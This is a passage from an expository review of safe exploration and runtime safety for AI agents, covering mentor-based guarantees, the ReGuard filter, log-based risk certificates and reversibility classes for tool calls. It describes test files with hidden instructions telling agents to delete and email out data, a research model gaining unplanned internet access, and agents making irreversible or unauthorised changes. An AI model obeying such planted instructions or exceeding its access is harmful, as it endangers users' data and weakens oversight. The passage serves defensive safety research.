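With ten dimensions, the 2025 formula reaches 1% only after $10^{44}$ steps. These are upper bounds, so a real agent might need far fewer questions, but the guarantee is very weak for an agent that describes its surroundings with dozens of variables. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when $n$ is large, their bounds barely improve on asking at every step, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that initial recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

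The agent must also be able to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. In the toy car example, a mentor can safely coast at $(7,3)$, because the car can still stop from $(4,3)$. One metre closer, at $(6,3)$, coasting leads to the doomed state $(3,3)$. An agent that treats these two states as similar will copy the wrong action and crash. To be safe, it has to treat every state as unfamiliar until it has asked the mentor what to do there. That is easy with 40 states, but a robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so it would always have to ask. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

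The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, the agent may too. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better not to use AI in a high-stakes application that has no safe mentor. They would also like agents to learn caution without a mentor, from bad but non-catastrophic experiences, as people do after food poisoning, but their model doesn't yet cover this.

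## Applying the definitions to language-model agents

The agents so far have mostly been cars, drones and robots, whose state can be described by a few numbers. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by calling software tools. It might search a website, edit a file or send an email, then read the result as text and choose the next call. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that a control engineer can treat the model as the controller and the surrounding software as the system under control. The definitions of safety therefore still apply, but they are much harder to use.

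Language-model agents have no short list of physical variables to use as the state. The natural choice is the whole transcript of the task, which keeps growing and still leaves out much of what matters, such as who else is editing a file. Even a simple system's state becomes large when it is described in words. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) had a language model steer a simulated car with three state variables. Inside the model, the text about the car and its surroundings became a block of 370 by 1,024 numbers, while grid solvers can handle about six variables.

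Error states are also hard to write down, because the same action can be harmless or disastrous depending on what the user wanted. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), language models had to work out unwritten rules from warnings that indicated only whether something was dangerous. With Claude Sonnet, the method reached a median of zero warnings in all five test environments. But the designers had already decided what was dangerous, and the agent had to trigger warnings to learn from them.

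Agents can also take actions that nobody can undo. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a chatbot's user can ignore a wrong answer, but an agent's mistake changes something outside the conversation. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) adds that graphical programs often ask for confirmation or offer an undo button, whereas a typed command can delete a database table immediately and permanently.

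The usual precaution is to train the agent in a sandbox, a copy of the software where its actions have no real effects. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls this essential, because reinforcement learning makes an agent try actions that its designers never anticipated. As with robots, this is enough only if the copy is accurate and nothing can get out of it. In real use, the agent still meets situations that the copy didn't contain.

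### A recovery policy that reads text

Most guardrails for language models classify a proposed output and refuse it if it looks unsafe. Pandya and colleagues argue that refusing can also be dangerous. For example, if a model declines to steer a car heading for an obstacle, the car crashes. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a safety filter with its own recovery policy.

ReGuard estimates the safety value function from text. The safety margin measures outcomes in the world, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget, so nobody has to label sentences as dangerous. A language model with a billion parameters learns to predict the smallest future margin in a simulator that supplies the margin, using Fisac and colleagues' discounted update. The driving task is a reach-avoid problem because the car also has to reach a destination. When a proposed action has a predicted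 value of zero or less, ReGuard replaces that action with one of its own.

One task was to bring a shopping cart below $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. A cart is doomed if it would still cost $50 or more without its five most expensive items. Removing a cheap item first can doom a cart because it uses one of the five removals. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model before safety training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training. Eight carts are too few to tell the methods apart.

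The driving test was larger and included a "privileged" guardrail with access to the car's true position and heading, and two guardrails trained on a label for each action instead of on outcomes.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Labels from the privileged guardrail | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Labels from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
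| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard's performance was fairly close to the privileged guardrail's, although ReGuard received only text as input. The general models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

ReGuard's main weakness is that it overestimates its recovery policy. It correctly predicted the outcome in 99% of cases where the policy could still save the car, but in only 56% of cases where the policy was going to fail, so it allowed 44% of the actions it should have blocked. The discount may be partly responsible, since it makes states that lead to failure look safer. Simulating the recovery policy, as PS2-RL does, would avoid the error, but engineers rarely have an accurate model of a website or a person.

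Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, that they trained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it stopped the simulation when it predicted a failure. Cars reached the goal no more often than they did without it. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, because a monitor that predicts only one step ahead takes over too late, as it would with the toy car at $(1,2)$.

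In the last task, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that responded only to urgent-sounding advice, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct action, so the task mostly tested whether it could persuade the driver.

The method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks have none. ReGuard also enforces one fixed constraint. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) addresses this second limitation with a single learned filter that takes the constraint as a written instruction, so users can change the constraint without retraining.

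### A certificate from logs

Baheri and Wei's filter uses logs of earlier tasks, which agents usually keep anyway, and needs neither a simulator nor training. An engineer defines the state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent may write files and whether it has the user's confirmation. The actions are types of tool call, plus a halt action that hands control to a person.

The filter lists the permitted actions in each state. It comes with an upper bound on the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm within $T$ steps, which is Geibel and Wysotzki's risk with a time limit. The calculation has four steps:

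1. For each state and action, it estimates the probabilities of the next states from the logs.
2. It considers every distribution whose probabilities differ from the estimates by at most $\beta$ in total, where

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

3. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the highest possible risk with $j$ steps left:

$$\bar V_j(s) = \max_{a}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{j-1}(s')$$

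4. If the risk at the start is above the chosen limit, it forbids one more action and repeats the third step.

Here $n$ is the number of logged results for that state and action, $k$ is the number of possible next states, $R$ is the number of state-action pairs, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the logs are misleading. In the third step, $a$ ranges over the permitted actions and $q$ ranges over the distributions from the second step. The risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after halting.

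With $n = 1000$, $k = 2$, $R = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is about 0.13. An action that never caused harm in the logs could still cause harm about 6.4% of the time. This figure is half of $\beta$ because moving probability from one state to another changes the probabilities of both. If the logs contain too few results for an action, the calculation uses the worst of that action's possible next states.

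The formula uses the most dangerous permitted action, so the agent itself counts as an opponent, unlike in ordinary reachability analysis. The bound therefore holds for any model that the filter constrains, and a company can replace the model without recalculating the bound.

The guarantee has five assumptions:

- The current facts and the action fix the probabilities of the next facts, whatever else is in the transcript.
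- Harm is permanent.
- The agent can always halt, and halting is safe.
- The tools respond in the same way whichever model calls them.
- The engineer knows every next state that each call might lead to.

The halting assumption, that the agent can always stop before it does harm, makes the problem much easier because no state then makes harm unavoidable. The assumption is reasonable for an agent deleting files, but it is wrong for Pandya and colleagues' car.

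Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 squares with a block of nine unsafe ones in the middle. With 12,000 logged episodes and a risk limit of 0.10, the certified upper bound on risk was 0.072, and the true worst-case risk was 0.009. They repeated this with 100 sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk was below the certified bound every time. In the main run, though, the filter had to forbid about half of all state-action pairs.

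In a simulated file system, the logs came from a careful agent that never took a dangerous action. A filter that treated the probabilities estimated from these logs as exact therefore certified zero risk, and an adversarial agent caused harm in every test. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked the dangerous actions because it had no data on them. It forbade 4.2% of state-action pairs, while a rule against any action that appeared fewer than ten times in the logs forbade 80.2%.

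They then put the same filter around a scripted agent and six versions of small language models. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained hidden instructions to delete data and email it out. The seven agents caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of their episodes without the filter, and in none of 1,050 episodes with it. The largest model completed its task 55.3% of the time with or without the filter. A smaller model's completion rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% with the filter, because after its first attempt was blocked, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

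The assumption about the transcript is the most worrying. Baheri and Wei tested it by checking whether the previous state still helped to predict the next one. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of seven cases. It found none with all the facts included, but they stress that such a test can only refute a choice of facts, not prove it right. Small errors also add up over the steps of a task. If the history can shift the probabilities by a total of $\eta$, the bound may rise by $T\eta/2$ over $T$ steps. In the ten-step file-system task, an $\eta$ of 0.08 could raise the bound by 0.4, eight times the risk limit of 0.05. Baheri and Wei measured an $\eta$ of about that size in this task, although chance alone could explain it.

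The guarantee also fails if the engineer leaves a state out of the list of possible next states. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026. This is an example of a system reaching an unwanted state through a transition nobody modelled.

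### Sorting actions by whether the agent can undo them

The return definition looks attractive for software, where undo buttons and backups are common. *POLAR* (2026) notes that in classical planning, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. This is close to Moldovan and Abbeel's definition with a safety level of 1.

Two groups have proposed finer scales. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort tool calls into five classes to decide when an agent needs approval. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use four classes to identify what an agent can still change if the user revises the task halfway through. The table roughly aligns the two scales and adds what the return definition would require.

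| Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | Example | Can the agent return home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Idempotent | Reading a file | It never left |
| Restorable | Reversible | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Yes, if restoring the copy works |
| Compensable | Compensable | Booking a ticket with a cancellation fee | Only if home includes having paid the fee |
| Hard to recover | Compensable or irreversible, depending on the cost | Changing access rights that only an administrator can restore | Not by itself |
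| Irreversible | Irreversible | Sending private data to an outsider | No, if the state records who has seen the data |

The last row is another example of the pothole problem. An agent can delete a message it has posted and make the website look as it did before, but people may already have read the message. Waghmare and Sufi therefore call a change restorable only if it meets three conditions: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

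The experiments also show that returning to the starting state can itself do harm when other people are changing the same things, a problem that the toy car and the Mars rover don't have. If an agent edits a file and a colleague then adds a paragraph, restoring the saved copy brings back the starting state exactly but erases the colleague's work. This happened in every test with a later edit. A merge that removed only the agent's change preserved the new paragraph, but when the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the merge left the file unchanged.

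Both scales classify single calls, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel argued that safety depends on the whole policy. Waghmare and Sufi partly allow for this with a rule based on the session so far. Once the agent has read any data, a call that could send data to an unapproved destination counts as irreversible. They replayed recorded runs and found 29 in which they could trace a successful attack to one action. Their rule would have required approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have caused nine more interruptions in total than the simpler rule. It would have caught the 11 additional actions only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

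An agent under this scheme asks a person for help when an action is hard to undo, whereas the agents of Plaut and colleagues ask when the situation is unfamiliar. Someone still has to classify the tools correctly, and labelling actions in this way involves much of the work of labelling error states. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools with AI assistance. When one of them reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter.

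Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility"; for example, better planning can't unsend an email. This conclusion follows almost directly from their definitions, but it leads to a useful rule. When the user changes the task, the agent finds its earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be undone exactly. It goes back to just before that action, compensates as far as possible for what it did afterwards, and continues from there. In tests with simulated tools, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, while restarting from scratch scored 3.17 and discarded 11.41.

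Current tests rarely measure safety in these senses. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmarks it reviewed count a task as solved even if the agent made an irreversible change and left no way to trace and repair it. For example, an agent can get full marks for making a payment that turns out to be unauthorised.

### Whose mistakes count?

Filters, certificates and reversibility classes all rely on an engineer outside the system to decide what counts as harm. In early 2020, AI alignment researchers debated online whether this is the right way to think about safe exploration.

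Rohin Shah remarked that safe exploration in machine learning means that the agent doesn't make accidental mistakes. Evan Hubinger replied that this depends on whose accidents are meant. An accident could be any failure the engineer didn't intend, which would cover most of AI safety. It could also be a failure the model didn't intend, but that makes sense only if the model has intentions, and Hubinger considered avoiding such failures a matter of competence, not safety.

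This last step is the weakest part of his argument. A competent agent still doesn't know what an untried action will do, and if the action is irreversible, the agent may not get to use what it learns. It can also hurt people by mistake.

Hubinger proposed a different definition, based on what training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning already rewards exploration within an episode, such as a driver testing the brakes at the start of a trip to drive better on that trip. Designers have to deliberately add exploration across episodes, in which an agent gives up reward now to provide data for later episodes, as an ε-greedy driver does by accelerating at random. For Hubinger, safe exploration research aims to make exploration across episodes less damaging.

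He thought that random exploration was fairly easy to make safe on average, since it only requires a safe environment, but that exploration a model has learned to do was harder to make safe. A model with a goal of its own would explore to pursue that goal better, and would have no reason to look for evidence that its designers had wanted a different one. None of the five definitions covers this problem, because they apply to states and actions, not goals. But the argument assumes that training produces a model with a goal of its own, and Shah pointed out that the agents in Safety Gym have no such goal.

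Shah agreed that the engineer's point of view doesn't suit very powerful systems. He had been describing how researchers use the term, and he thought their usage made sense for a self-driving car that should learn without any collisions. Engineers know what a collision is and can use that knowledge to guide training, as they do with human blocking and shields. He also asked for a case in which improving exploration across episodes would differ from preventing accidents, and Hubinger didn't give one. Shah's defence depends on the engineer being able to recognise a mistake, ideally before it happens. That is a safe assumption for collisions but less so for tool calls, where a second look at Waghmare and Sufi's classes changed about half of them.

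A researcher who had worked on Safety Gym expected that the boundaries between episodes would disappear, since people learn without them, and that the two kinds of exploration would merge. Hubinger answered that even without episodes, one could still ask whether training rewards a particular act of exploration. The researcher also considered it important to learn about safety from as little experience as possible, whereas current methods learn to avoid a wall only after hitting it many times. Learning about safety faster does not help, however, if the first mistake is fatal.

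Another participant suggested dropping the special term and looking for algorithms with low regret over the agent's whole lifetime. If catastrophes account for most of the possible regret, an algorithm that keeps regret low has to be safe. But such an algorithm may not exist. When actions are irreversible and the agent knows nothing about them in advance, Plaut and colleagues could guarantee low regret only by letting the agent ask a mentor.
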